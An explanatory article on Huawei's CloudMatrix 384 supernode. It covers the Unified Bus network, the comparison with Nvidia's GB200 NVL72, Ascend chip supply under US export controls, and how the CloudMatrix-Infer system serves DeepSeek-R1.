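# Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and how it serves DeepSeek models

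## What is CloudMatrix 384, and how are its chips connected?

CloudMatrix 384 is an AI computing system from the Chinese technology company Huawei. It connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 192 of its Kunpeng general-purpose processors (CPUs) across 16 racks, over a network fast enough for software to treat them as one machine. Huawei calls the Ascend chips neural processing units (NPUs), and they do the work that Nvidia's graphics processors do in most AI data centres. Companies use the system to train large language models and to serve them, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests.

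Huawei announced the system in April 2025, and by June the head of its cloud business, Zhang Pingan, said it was running on Huawei Cloud. Huawei first showed it publicly on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where staff at the booth declined to talk about it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System to rival Nvidia’s most advanced AI* (2025). Most of the public detail comes from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a technical paper by Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work at Huawei and at the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow.

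Huawei sells the CloudMatrix 384 hardware under the name Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which it launched in March 2025. In his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, described CloudMatrix384 as a cloud service that Huawei Cloud built on those machines. Huawei's papers also use different names for the chip. Zuo and colleagues call it the "Ascend 910", the name of a chip launched in 2019, when they mean the newer 910C. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, by Huawei's xDeepServe Team (2025), uses the full name.

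"SuperPoD" and "supernode" mean the same thing. A Huawei keynote, reproduced at length in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), defines a supernode as several physical computers that are joined by fast links and share one system of memory addresses, so that they behave logically as a single computer.

Huawei built such a machine because US export restrictions keep it from the most advanced chip production processes, which pack more transistors into a chip and make chips that use less power for the same work. "We don't have access to advanced process nodes," Xu told the audience, so Huawei had chosen to make its breakthroughs by connecting more chips. Huawei began research on the network that connects them, the Unified Bus (UB), in 2019. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which IEEE ComSoc cites, likewise says that each chip is weaker than Nvidia's and that Huawei makes up for this with the number of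 chips and the design of the system around them.

More chips help only if they can exchange data quickly enough to avoid idling, and the models that became popular in 2025 require chips to exchange a lot of data.

### Why traffic between chips is a bottleneck

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, most layers contain many sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Its router picks eight of 256 experts in each MoE layer, so the model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token and does much less arithmetic than a network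 of similar capacity that uses all its parameters.

MoE models create a lot of traffic between chips. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 fills 671 GB, several times the memory of one chip, so operators spread the experts over many chips, an approach called expert parallelism (EP). Each token's list must travel to the chips that hold its eight experts (dispatch), and the eight results must come back to be added together (combine). In DeepSeek-R1 the list has 7,168 entries, or 14 KB in the 16-bit number format BF16. If every expert sits on a different chip, eight copies out and eight back come to 224 KB for one token in one layer. The next layer cannot start until the results are in, so delays add up through the model. The xDeepServe Team found that even on CloudMatrix's fast network, dispatch and combine took at least a quarter of the time that the system spent on MoE layers.

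A model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the prompt and can process all its tokens in parallel. Each parameter that a chip fetches from memory therefore serves many tokens, and the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each step fetches a great many parameters to produce a single new token per user, so memory speed is usually the limit.

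Decode also depends on a store of earlier results called the KV cache. To produce a token, the model compares it with every earlier token, using two sets of numbers, the keys and the values, that it computed when it first read each one. The cache keeps these in memory so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. It grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. Operators often run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so the cache has to pass from one group to the other. It may also have to move when a user's follow-up question goes to a chip that didn't process the earlier conversation.

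In an ordinary cluster, this traffic slows sharply when it leaves a server. Zuo and colleagues give typical speeds of about 256 GB/s inside a server and about 25 GB/s between servers. Many operators therefore keep each group of experts within one server, which limits how widely they can spread a model. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on communication software for CloudMatrix, reports that communication takes roughly 10% to 40% of total time when many chips serve a language model together, and 30% to 45% in training.

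CloudMatrix 384 suits these models well, but Huawei did not design it for them. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the initial design "predates the widespread adoption of MoE architectures", because such a system takes several years to develop. They treat the arrival of DeepSeek-R1 as proof of their foresight. Xu's account suggests, more simply, that Huawei had to combine many weaker chips and so needed fast links between them whatever model it ran, and that MoE models also turned out to need those links.

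### The chip and the node

Each Ascend 910C contains two identical pieces of silicon, called dies, joined by a fast internal link. Each die has 24 cores for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in a language model, and 48 cores for simpler operations on lists of numbers. It also has 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory inside the package, which it can read at 1.6 TB/s. The whole 910C, or NPU, therefore has 128 GB at 3.2 TB/s. The distinction matters when reading Huawei's results because software generally treats the machine as 768 dies, while Huawei often reports speeds per NPU.

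The chip calculates in 16-bit formats and in INT8, which stores each number as an 8-bit integer. It has no native support for FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses, which covers a wider range of values than INT8. Huawei must therefore convert DeepSeek's models to INT8 to run them in 8 bits. Zuo and colleagues argue that INT8 gives computing efficiency comparable to FP8's.

Eight NPUs, four CPUs and seven UB switch chips make up a node, which corresponds to a server in an ordinary cluster. Each rack of computing equipment holds four nodes, and there are twelve such racks. Multiplying up gives the totals for the machine:

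| | One die | One NPU | One node | Whole supernode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 16 | 768 |
| NPUs | – | 1 | 8 | 384 |
| CPUs | – | – | 4 | 192 |
| HBM | 64 GB | 128 GB | 1,024 GB | about 49 TB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 25.6 TB/s | about 1,229 TB/s |
| UB switch chips inside nodes | – | – | 7 | 336 |

Spreading a model over more nodes than it needs can speed up decoding, because each NPU has less memory to read. DeepSeek-R1 in 8-bit form fits in a single node, with some 350 GB to spare. But when a node serves many users at once, their tokens together use nearly every expert, so the node has to read nearly all 671 GB at each decode step. At 25.6 TB/s that takes about 26 milliseconds, before any other work. Over 160 NPUs, the same reading would take little more than one millisecond. This is an idealised estimate, since some parts of the model need a copy on every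 die, but the gain is large as long as the extra traffic between nodes doesn't use up the time saved.

### Three networks

CloudMatrix 384 has three separate networks. The first is UB, the scale-up network, which links every NPU and CPU in the supernode. It carries the dispatch and combine traffic of MoE models and lets the processors access each other's memory. A program on one NPU can map part of another NPU's HBM into its own address space and read it much like local memory. It can do the same with the memory attached to the CPUs, which Huawei pools to hold KV caches that any NPU can fetch.

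Remote memory is still slower than local memory. Hu and colleagues put UB's bandwidth at nearly 400 GB/s, about an eighth of the speed at which an NPU reads its own HBM. But UB is faster than remote direct memory access (RDMA), an older technique for reaching another machine's memory, which typically achieves tens of gigabytes a second. RDMA also needs more preparation, because the two sides must register the memory and exchange keys before the first transfer. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the equivalent step on UB was nine times faster on average.

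The second network uses RDMA. Only the NPUs connect to it, and it runs over a version of Ethernet so that it works with existing software and equipment. This scale-out network links a supernode to other supernodes and to servers with the older Ascend 910B chip. It also carries KV caches from the NPUs that handle prefill to those that handle decode, so these transfers don't compete with expert traffic on UB.

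The third network, the virtual private cloud (VPC) network, connects the supernode to the rest of the data centre. Each node reaches it through Huawei's Qingtian network card. Operators use the network to deploy and monitor software, and the supernode uses it to reach permanent storage and to exchange requests and answers with the outside world. Huawei would like to merge the RDMA and VPC networks eventually, but for now it keeps them separate for compatibility with existing data centres.

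### How the Unified Bus reaches every chip

UB has two tiers of switches. The first tier consists of seven switch chips inside each node. The second fills the four remaining racks, which contain no NPUs. Huawei divides this second tier into seven independent sub-planes of 16 switch chips, each with 48 ports. Much of the connection between racks is optical.

The wiring follows a simple rule. The first switch chip in every node connects only to the first sub-plane, the second chip only to the second sub-plane, and so on. Within its sub-plane, each node's chip has 16 links, one to each of the 16 second-tier chips. Counting the links from the nodes' side gives

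48 nodes × 7 switch chips × 16 links = 5,376 links,

and counting the ports on the other side gives

7 sub-planes × 16 switch chips × 48 ports = 5,376 ports.

Each second-tier chip has 48 ports, one for the link from each of the 48 nodes. Data going from one node to another passes through one second-tier chip. Each of the seven sub-planes has 16 of these chips, so there are 112 possible routes between any two nodes. The 48 nodes use every port, so a larger supernode would need switches with more ports, another tier or a different layout.

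CloudMatrix 384's network is non-blocking, which means that all its nodes can send at full rate at the same time. The links leaving each node have the same total bandwidth as the UB network inside it, and the second tier of switches has a port for every one of them. Many data-centre networks save money by giving a group of servers less bandwidth to the rest of the network than the servers have among themselves. If 32 links enter a switch from the servers and only 16 leave it towards the rest of the network, half the traffic has to queue when every server sends to a distant one at full speed. Congestion is still possible in CloudMatrix 384 if many chips send to the same destination at once, because the link into that destination has limited bandwidth. This can happen in an MoE model when many tokens are routed to the same expert.

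Zuo and colleagues report that communicating between nodes, rather than within one, reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than one microsecond of delay. A year later, Hu and colleagues, from Peking University, Huawei and other institutions, measured a larger gap. They found 170 GB/s and a delay of 0.7 microseconds between NPUs in the same node, and 150 GB/s and 2.1 microseconds between NPUs in different nodes. Bandwidth therefore fell by about 12%, and delay rose by 1.4 microseconds. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, because results depend on the size of the transfer and which part of the chip carries it out, but the later one is a reason to treat "under 3%" as a favourable case. Both reductions are much smaller than the tenfold drop in bandwidth when data leaves an ordinary server.

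The delay may matter more than the lost bandwidth. Zuo and colleagues argue that its effect is negligible because AI workloads mostly depend on bandwidth. This seems right for large transfers, but small messages are more sensitive to delay. Hu and colleagues tested a standard method of sharing data in which chips pass pieces around a ring in many small steps. With 64 KB messages, about 77% of the time went on synchronisation, or keeping the chips in step with one another. Sending everything directly in a single step was up to 4.5 times faster. Decode produces many small messages, so software written for ordinary clusters will waste some of this network's performance.

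### Deployment

By Huawei's own counts, deployments have grown quickly. In September 2025, Xu said the company had deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs for over 20 customers. *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026) reports that more than 750 were in commercial use by July 2026, in industries including telecommunications, finance, education and health care. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

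Some coverage of the same conference applied that number to Ascend supernodes in general, which would include the successor model that had just entered commercial use. One such report, *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相* (王, 2026), gives a figure of more than 370 customers. Huawei is counting machines rather than chips. Each Atlas 900 A3 holds "up to" 384 NPUs, so a thousand of them would contain 384,000 if all were full, and fewer if some customers bought smaller configurations.

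## How does it compare with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72?

CloudMatrix 384 has more computing power, memory and memory bandwidth than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, but it needs over five times as many chips and about four times as much electricity. The GB200 NVL72 was one of Nvidia's top systems when Huawei announced CloudMatrix. It links 72 Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs) and 36 CPUs in a single liquid-cooled rack.

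Most published comparisons draw on *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an April 2025 analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie of SemiAnalysis. They estimated that an Ascend 910C has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell GPU, so having five times as many chips more than makes up the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* builds on their work and adds absolute figures, with slightly different ratios. According to IEEE ComSoc, Huawei cited "early reports" for the numbers, so its own statements don't independently confirm them.

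| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio, Patel and colleagues | Ratio, Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | about 5 | 5.3 |
| Dense BF16 | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | almost 2 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Power per BF16 operation | 0.81 W/TFLOPS | 1.87 W/TFLOPS | 2.5 | 2.3 |
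| Power per TB/s of bandwidth | 252 W | 455 W | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Power per TB of HBM | 10.5 kW | 11.4 kW | 1.2 | 1.1 |

### Power and efficiency

Published figures for the efficiency gap range from 2.3 to 2.6 times, mainly because analysts disagree about how much power the machines draw. They use the same computing speeds, 300 and 180 PFLOPS, which is a ratio of 1.67. Dividing the power ratio by 1.67 gives the extra power for each operation:

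4.1 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 2.5 (Patel and colleagues' power ratio)

(559 kW ÷ 145 kW) ÷ 1.67 ≈ 2.3 (Tom's Hardware's power figures)

*Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, an article on the German technology site heise, also puts CloudMatrix at about 560 kW. The 2.6 figure comes from the subtitle of Patel and colleagues' own article and would require a power ratio of about 4.3. These estimates are too rough to support anything more exact than "about two and a half times".

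The gap is smaller for memory than for arithmetic. Decode usually depends on memory speed, so the bandwidth ratio of 1.8 or 1.9 is probably a better guide to how much more power CloudMatrix needs to generate the same text. Huawei spreads the load over 16 racks that average about 35 kW each, while Nvidia's single rack draws 145 kW. CloudMatrix therefore needs much more floor space, but there is less heat to remove from each rack.

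### What the BF16 comparison leaves out

Blackwell GPUs can also calculate in FP8 and FP4, and their speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. The 910C has an 8-bit format, INT8, but no 4-bit one.

Most of the speeds on Nvidia's data sheet assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a regular pattern. Dense speeds, which don't rely on this, are half as high. Nvidia lists 720 PFLOPS in FP8, so the dense figure is 360. For FP4 it lists both, 1,440 PFLOPS with sparsity and 720 without. SemiAnalysis's dense speeds per chip add up to the same totals. When heise compares 1,440 PFLOPS in FP4 with CloudMatrix's 300 in BF16, it mixes a sparse figure with a dense one.

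Huawei's INT8 speed follows from results that Zuo and colleagues report for prefill. They give 6,688 tokens a second per NPU and an efficiency of 4.45 tokens a second per TFLOPS. Dividing one by the other gives about 1,500 TFLOPS of INT8 per NPU, or 577 PFLOPS for all 384. (If BF16 runs at half that speed, the machine's BF16 total is 289 PFLOPS, slightly below the usual 300.)

| Dense speed | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | CloudMatrix ÷ GB200 |
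|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 180 PFLOPS (BF16) | 300 PFLOPS (BF16) | 1.7 |
| 8-bit | 360 PFLOPS (FP8) | 577 PFLOPS (INT8) | 1.6 |
| Fastest format | 720 PFLOPS (FP4) | 577 PFLOPS (INT8) | 0.8 |

CloudMatrix keeps most of its lead in 8-bit arithmetic, the relevant comparison for DeepSeek-R1. But for models that stay accurate in FP4, a less precise 4-bit format, Nvidia's rack is 25% faster and uses about a fifth as much power per operation.

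### Optical links and price

Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers in CloudMatrix 384, or 18 per NPU, each with a capacity of 400 gigabits a second. A transceiver turns electrical signals into light and back, and a fibre link needs one at each end. The subtitle of their article has 14 per chip, which fits seven scale-up links per NPU with two transceivers each, and would leave four for the scale-out network. Tom's Hardware gives the capacity as 800 gigabits, but this looks like a mistake, because its own table lists 2,800 gigabits a second of scale-up bandwidth per NPU, which is seven times 400.

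The design probably uses some copper, although the same subtitle describes it as "100% Optics, 0% Copper". Zuo and colleagues, writing two months later, place the first tier of switches on the same boards as the NPUs, where electrical wiring is enough. A 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips by the research group Epoch AI describes copper links within racks and optical links between them.

In 2022 Nvidia announced Ranger, a system similar to Huawei's that would have connected 256 H100 GPUs through two tiers of switches and a large number of optical transceivers. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never put it into production because it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable. The GB200 NVL72 can connect its GPUs with copper because they all sit in one rack, whereas Huawei's 384 NPUs fill twelve racks.

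Huawei has since tried to reduce power use in its next design, which places optical units called Hi-ONE close to the chips. According to TechNode, Huawei said in September 2026 that 5,500 of these units would replace 40,000 ordinary transceivers in one supernode and save more than 550 kW. That is about 14 W for each transceiver replaced, and the total is roughly the power draw of an entire CloudMatrix 384.

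The best available price for CloudMatrix 384 is about $8 million, a Financial Times figure that the market research firm TrendForce repeats. A rough minimum for the Nvidia system is $2.9 million, which would buy 72 B300 GPUs at Epoch AI's price of $40,000 each, without any CPUs, switches or cooling. The B300 is the successor to the GPU in the GB200 NVL72. At $8 million, CloudMatrix is cheaper per unit of BF16 speed only if the GB200 NVL72 costs more than $4.8 million, and cheaper per unit of memory bandwidth only if it costs more than about $3.75 million. CloudMatrix is therefore probably more expensive for arithmetic, while the comparison for bandwidth is closer. Chinese companies can't choose freely between the two because US export controls bar them from buying the GB200 NVL72.

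### Is China short of chips rather than power?

Patel and colleagues accept that CloudMatrix is inefficient but argue that this hardly matters in China. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Power limits AI in the West but not in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has.
- Chips do limit AI in China, because of export controls and because Chinese factories have to discard many defective chips.
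- With power to spare, Huawei can afford to spread a system over many racks and connect them optically, and so make up for weaker chips.
- The extra power is therefore a real drawback, but it doesn't limit what China can build.

Tom's Hardware reports electricity prices as low as $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that rate, running CloudMatrix at 559 kW for a year would cost about $274,000, or 3.4% of its reported price.

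CloudMatrix needs five times as many chips as the GB200 NVL72, which seems wasteful if chips are scarce. The gap is still large when measured by silicon area. Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's two dies at about 665 square millimetres, and Blackwell's two dies are each close to the manufacturing limit of about 850. On those figures, leaving switches aside, CloudMatrix has 4.2 times the silicon for 1.67 times the BF16 speed, or 2.5 times as much silicon per operation. It also has more than twice as much HBM per operation. Huawei's machine therefore uses more power than Nvidia's without saving silicon.

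One reply is that Huawei can't make a chip like Blackwell, so CloudMatrix 384 should be compared with the same 384 NPUs in ordinary servers rather than with Nvidia's system. Linking the NPUs into a supernode requires more power, switches and optics, but no more NPUs. If each NPU then spends less time waiting for data, fewer are needed for the same work. This seems to be the best version of the argument, but its strength depends on how much more work the linked NPUs do.

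Patel and colleagues also reply that Huawei had more chips than people thought. This matters for China's total computing power because better links can only get more out of the existing chips.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues thought Huawei had a large supply of chip parts, most of them foreign. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made 2.9 million Ascend dies, enough for 800,000 of the older 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs. Huawei had got around US sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. It had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM, mainly from Samsung, which was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about 4,200 full CloudMatrix machines. The US controls covered HBM sold on its own but not HBM packaged with a slow enough chip, so more was reaching China attached to cheap chips, from which Chinese companies could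 remove it.

They also expected SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to reach nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month during 2025. Patel argued in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that SMIC could make millions of Ascends even if only 20% of its chips worked. A later teardown by the firm TechInsights supported the account of where the 910C's parts came from. The firm found TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both Korean companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls.

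By September 2025, memory looked like the main constraint on Ascend production. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year, 653,000 of them 910Cs. They argued that SMIC would soon be able to make enough dies, but that China would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by about the end of the year. They expected CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, to produce only about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Without more smuggling, they expected, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

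Other forecasts were higher. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was aiming to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and Notebookcheck, a technology site, estimated that it could make at most about a million.

Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends of all types in 2026, nearly twice its 2025 output:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, not HBM |
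| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Patel and colleagues correctly identified HBM as the bottleneck, though they were wrong about the total number of chips. Only 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips have HBM, slightly fewer than the total number of Ascends Huawei made in 2025. Huawei raised its output by designing the 950PR for prefill, which depends less on memory speed. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale.

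The figures for HBM are uncertain. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". In November 2026, Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Either Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM is too high, or Huawei has a supply that outsiders can't trace.

Even at the estimate of 1.5 million chips, Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI equates the computing power of those chips with that of 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents Nvidia will make in 2026. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply couldn't keep up with demand. The objection that chips are scarce therefore holds for China as a whole, even if linking them is the best use of the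 ones it has.

### What this implies for export controls

Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that the export controls were working, mainly by limiting China's supply of HBM. They estimated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000, if it had enough HBM for every die China could produce. They wanted tighter controls on HBM and the tools for making it, and warned that selling Nvidia's newer chips to China would relieve the shortage until Chinese production caught up.

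They also attributed much of Huawei's stockpile to the way the US introduced the controls. Officials announced the HBM restrictions on 2 December 2024 but required full compliance only from 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China, enough for about 875,000 910Cs.

Epoch AI likewise finds that the controls have slowed Huawei by limiting its memory supply and keeping it on older production processes. Huawei hopes to get around the production limit by stacking layers of circuits on top of each other. When it presented the idea in May 2026, analysts at Bernstein called it another "DeepSeek moment", according to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*. But Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip built this way until 2030.

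### How the two companies see it, and where they stand now

TechInsights' *Huawei’s CloudMatrix AI Supercomputer* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling Huawei "a formidable technology company" that is "not sitting still". The praise may be sincere, but it also serves Nvidia's interest in getting permission to sell more chips in China. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that Huawei's chips are a generation behind Nvidia's and that clusters can make up the difference, according to Oninvest's *Huawei has found a way to compete in the AI race*. Epoch AI estimates that the chips will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

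Both companies have newer systems. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 still has 72 GPUs but raises the memory to about 20 TB and dense FP4 speed to 15,000 TFLOPS per GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Epoch AI lists its successor, built on the Rubin GPU, for the second half of 2026, and cites reports that a 576-GPU system has slipped to 2028. Huawei showed its Atlas 950 supernode in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *China AI compute race enters supernode era* (Li, 2026). It can link up to 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI notes that, unlike those in CloudMatrix 384, they can't all communicate at full speed at once. In September 2026 Huawei announced a supernode with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, 8,000 PFLOPS of FP8 and about 1,000 TB of HBM, and said the chips would arrive in the first and third quarters of 2027. Each chip would have about 2 PFLOPS of FP8, compared with 5 for each GPU in the GB200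 NVL72.

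## How does it serve DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters across 61 layers. In each MoE layer, every token passes through a shared expert and eight others that the router picks from 256. Two other features affect how operators run the model. It compresses the keys and values in its KV cache, which makes the cache up to 93.3% smaller, and it has a small extra module that predicts one token ahead.

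CloudMatrix-Infer, the serving system that Zuo and colleagues tested on DeepSeek-R1, divides the work among three pools: NPUs for prefill, NPUs for decode, and a shared store of KV caches in CPU memory. The tests used 256 of the 384 NPUs in one machine, with 160 for decode and six groups of 16 (96 in total) for prefill. The caching pool used the CPU memory of the 32 nodes that contain these NPUs. Operators can assign more NPUs to prefill for long prompts, or to decode for long answers.

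### Where a request goes

When a request arrives, the scheduler reserves space for its KV cache on a decode node and sends the prompt to a prefill group that has little work. It does this in the background, so other users' answers don't pause.

Many serving systems are less free to choose where to send a prompt. Zuo and colleagues contrast theirs with Nvidia's Dynamo and with Mooncake, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed for its Kimi chatbot. These systems usually send a follow-up question to the node that already holds the conversation's KV cache, because fetching the cache from another node over an ordinary network is about ten times slower than reading it locally. If many users ask about the same long document, the node with the document's cache becomes busy while others sit idle. The scheduler must then let requests queue, copy the cache to another node, or recompute it there.

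Because UB gives every NPU roughly equal access to the pooled caches, CloudMatrix-Infer's scheduler can assign requests based only on how busy each group is, regardless of where the caches are.

### Reusing earlier prompts

The caching pool stores KV caches in blocks of 128 to 512 tokens. The system labels each block with a code computed from its tokens and those before them, so identical passages get identical labels and the pool keeps only one copy. For a new prompt, the prefill group looks up the labels, fetches any blocks that match and computes only the rest. It then saves the new blocks in the background.

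Cached keys and values can be reused only from the start of a prompt, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Models like DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning before they answer, and chat services usually leave that reasoning out of the next prompt. The answer then moves to an earlier position, and its cached keys and values are no longer valid. CloudMatrix-Infer therefore doesn't normally keep the caches that R1 produces during decode, and prefill has to process each answer again when the user replies.

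Zuo and colleagues tested the pool with prompts of 4,096 tokens. When 90% of the tokens came from the cache, prefill throughput was 2.28 times the throughput without caching, and the time to the first token (TTFT) fell by 59%, from about 2.5 seconds to one second. With 50% reuse, TTFT fell by 34%. The 50% case is probably closer to ordinary use, since DeepSeek has reported a reuse rate of 56.3% in its service. Even at 90% reuse, when only a tenth of the tokens were new, prefill took 44% as long as it did without caching, because fetching the cache takes time and the model still has to compare each new token with the whole prompt.

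The fast network accounts for part of the gain. Fetching the same caches over UB gave up to 1.52 times the throughput of fetching them over the slower VPC network. But the tests didn't include Dynamo or Mooncake, so they don't show that a shared pool is better than sending each request to where its cache is stored.

The pool can also hold the model itself. If eight copies of DeepSeek-R1 load separately from ordinary cloud storage, they share the same 2.5 GB/s connection and take about 2,560 seconds. Loading the model once into the pool and sharing it takes about 320 seconds, and later loads from the pool take about five seconds. Zuo and colleagues describe these times as illustrative.

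### Prefill

Each prefill group has 32 dies, and each die holds ten experts: eight of the model's 256 routed experts, a copy of the shared expert, and an extra copy of a heavily used routed expert.

Prompts vary in length, so if each die handled the attention calculations for its own prompts, dies with short prompts would finish early and wait. CloudMatrix-Infer instead joins the prompts end to end and cuts the result into equal pieces, one for each die. The central step of attention compares tokens across a whole prompt, so for that step the system divides the model's attention heads among the dies. Each head is a set of comparisons that can be calculated independently. Switching between the two arrangements requires two extra exchanges of data. Zuo and colleagues don't measure the gain from this method separately.

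They do measure the gain from overlapping communication with calculation. The system splits each batch in half, and the chips calculate with one half while the tokens of the other travel between them. DeepSeek does this too, but on Nvidia's chips communication takes up processors that could otherwise calculate. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 20 of the 132 processor blocks in each H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, for communication. R1 shares V3's design.

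The Ascend 910C's matrix cores handle attention and the experts, its simpler vector cores sort tokens and add up results, and a copy engine moves the data. Overlapping these jobs raised prefill throughput by 23% to 31%, depending on prompt length.

When prefill ends, the KV cache moves to the decode NPUs over the RDMA network, which is fast enough because each request needs this transfer only once.

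### One expert on each die

Decode runs on 320 dies with one expert each (EP320). Of these, 256 hold different experts, 32 hold copies of the shared expert, and 32 hold extra copies of the busiest experts. Each die also computes attention for its own users.

The 32 shared copies balance the load. With 96 tokens on each die, the system handles 320 × 96 = 30,720 tokens at a time. If the router spread them evenly, each expert would receive

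30,720 tokens × 8 choices ÷ 256 experts = 960 tokens,

and each copy of the shared expert would receive

30,720 tokens ÷ 32 copies = 960 tokens.

In practice the router favours some experts, which is why the system needs the spares.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* described this layout before Huawei used it, with decoding on 320 H800s, one expert on each, and 64 of the GPUs holding shared and spare experts. In the later deployment that Zuo and colleagues use for comparison, DeepSeek used 144 GPUs with three experts each.

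### Dispatch and combine, step by step

The usual method needs three rounds of communication in each MoE layer. The chips first tell each other how many tokens to expect, then send the tokens, and finally return the results. The number of tokens changes every time, so the CPU also has to keep stepping in to allocate memory. CloudMatrix-Infer replaces all this with two operations. Dispatch works as follows:

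1. A vector core converts a token's list of numbers from BF16 to INT8, which halves it from 14 KB to 7 KB. It adds a scaling factor for recovering the approximate original values. With padding, the message comes to 7.5 KB.
2. The core writes the message straight into the memory of the die that holds the chosen expert. This avoids the copy engine, which is slow to start. While one token is on its way, the core prepares the next.
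3. When a die has sent all its tokens, it sends each destination a count and a signal that the data is complete.
4. Each receiving die waits for the signals from all the others, then gathers its tokens into one block for the expert to process.

Combine runs in the opposite direction. Each expert's die writes its results in BF16 back to the dies that the tokens came from. When all the results for a token have arrived, the die it came from weights and adds them.

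Direct writing is safe only if the sender knows that the space at the other end is free. Each die therefore sets aside enough memory in advance for the most tokens that every other die could send:

dispatch: 320 dies × 96 tokens × 7.5 KB ≈ 225 MB

combine: 320 dies × 96 tokens × 14 KB ≈ 420 MB

The two need separate space because a fast die might start returning results while a slower one is still reading the tokens it received. Most of this memory stays empty, since a die has room for 30,720 tokens and receives about 960 on average. But reserving it avoids involving the CPU, and the total of 645 MB is only about 1% of a die's HBM. A die with two experts would need twice as much.

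### How fast is the communication?

Zuo and colleagues compared these operations with DeepEP, DeepSeek's own communication library, running on H800s. Each chip handled a batch of 128 tokens. The table gives the time for each operation, with the bandwidth per die or GPU in brackets:

| | EP8 | EP64 | EP256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch, H800 | 163 µs (46 GB/s) | 186 µs (40 GB/s) | 194 µs (39 GB/s) |
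| Dispatch, CloudMatrix | 116 µs (71 GB/s) | 141 µs (58 GB/s) | 152 µs (54 GB/s) |
| Combine, H800 | 318 µs (46 GB/s) | 353 µs (41 GB/s) | 360 µs (40 GB/s) |
| Combine, CloudMatrix | 118 µs (131 GB/s) | 150 µs (103 GB/s) | 149 µs (103 GB/s) |

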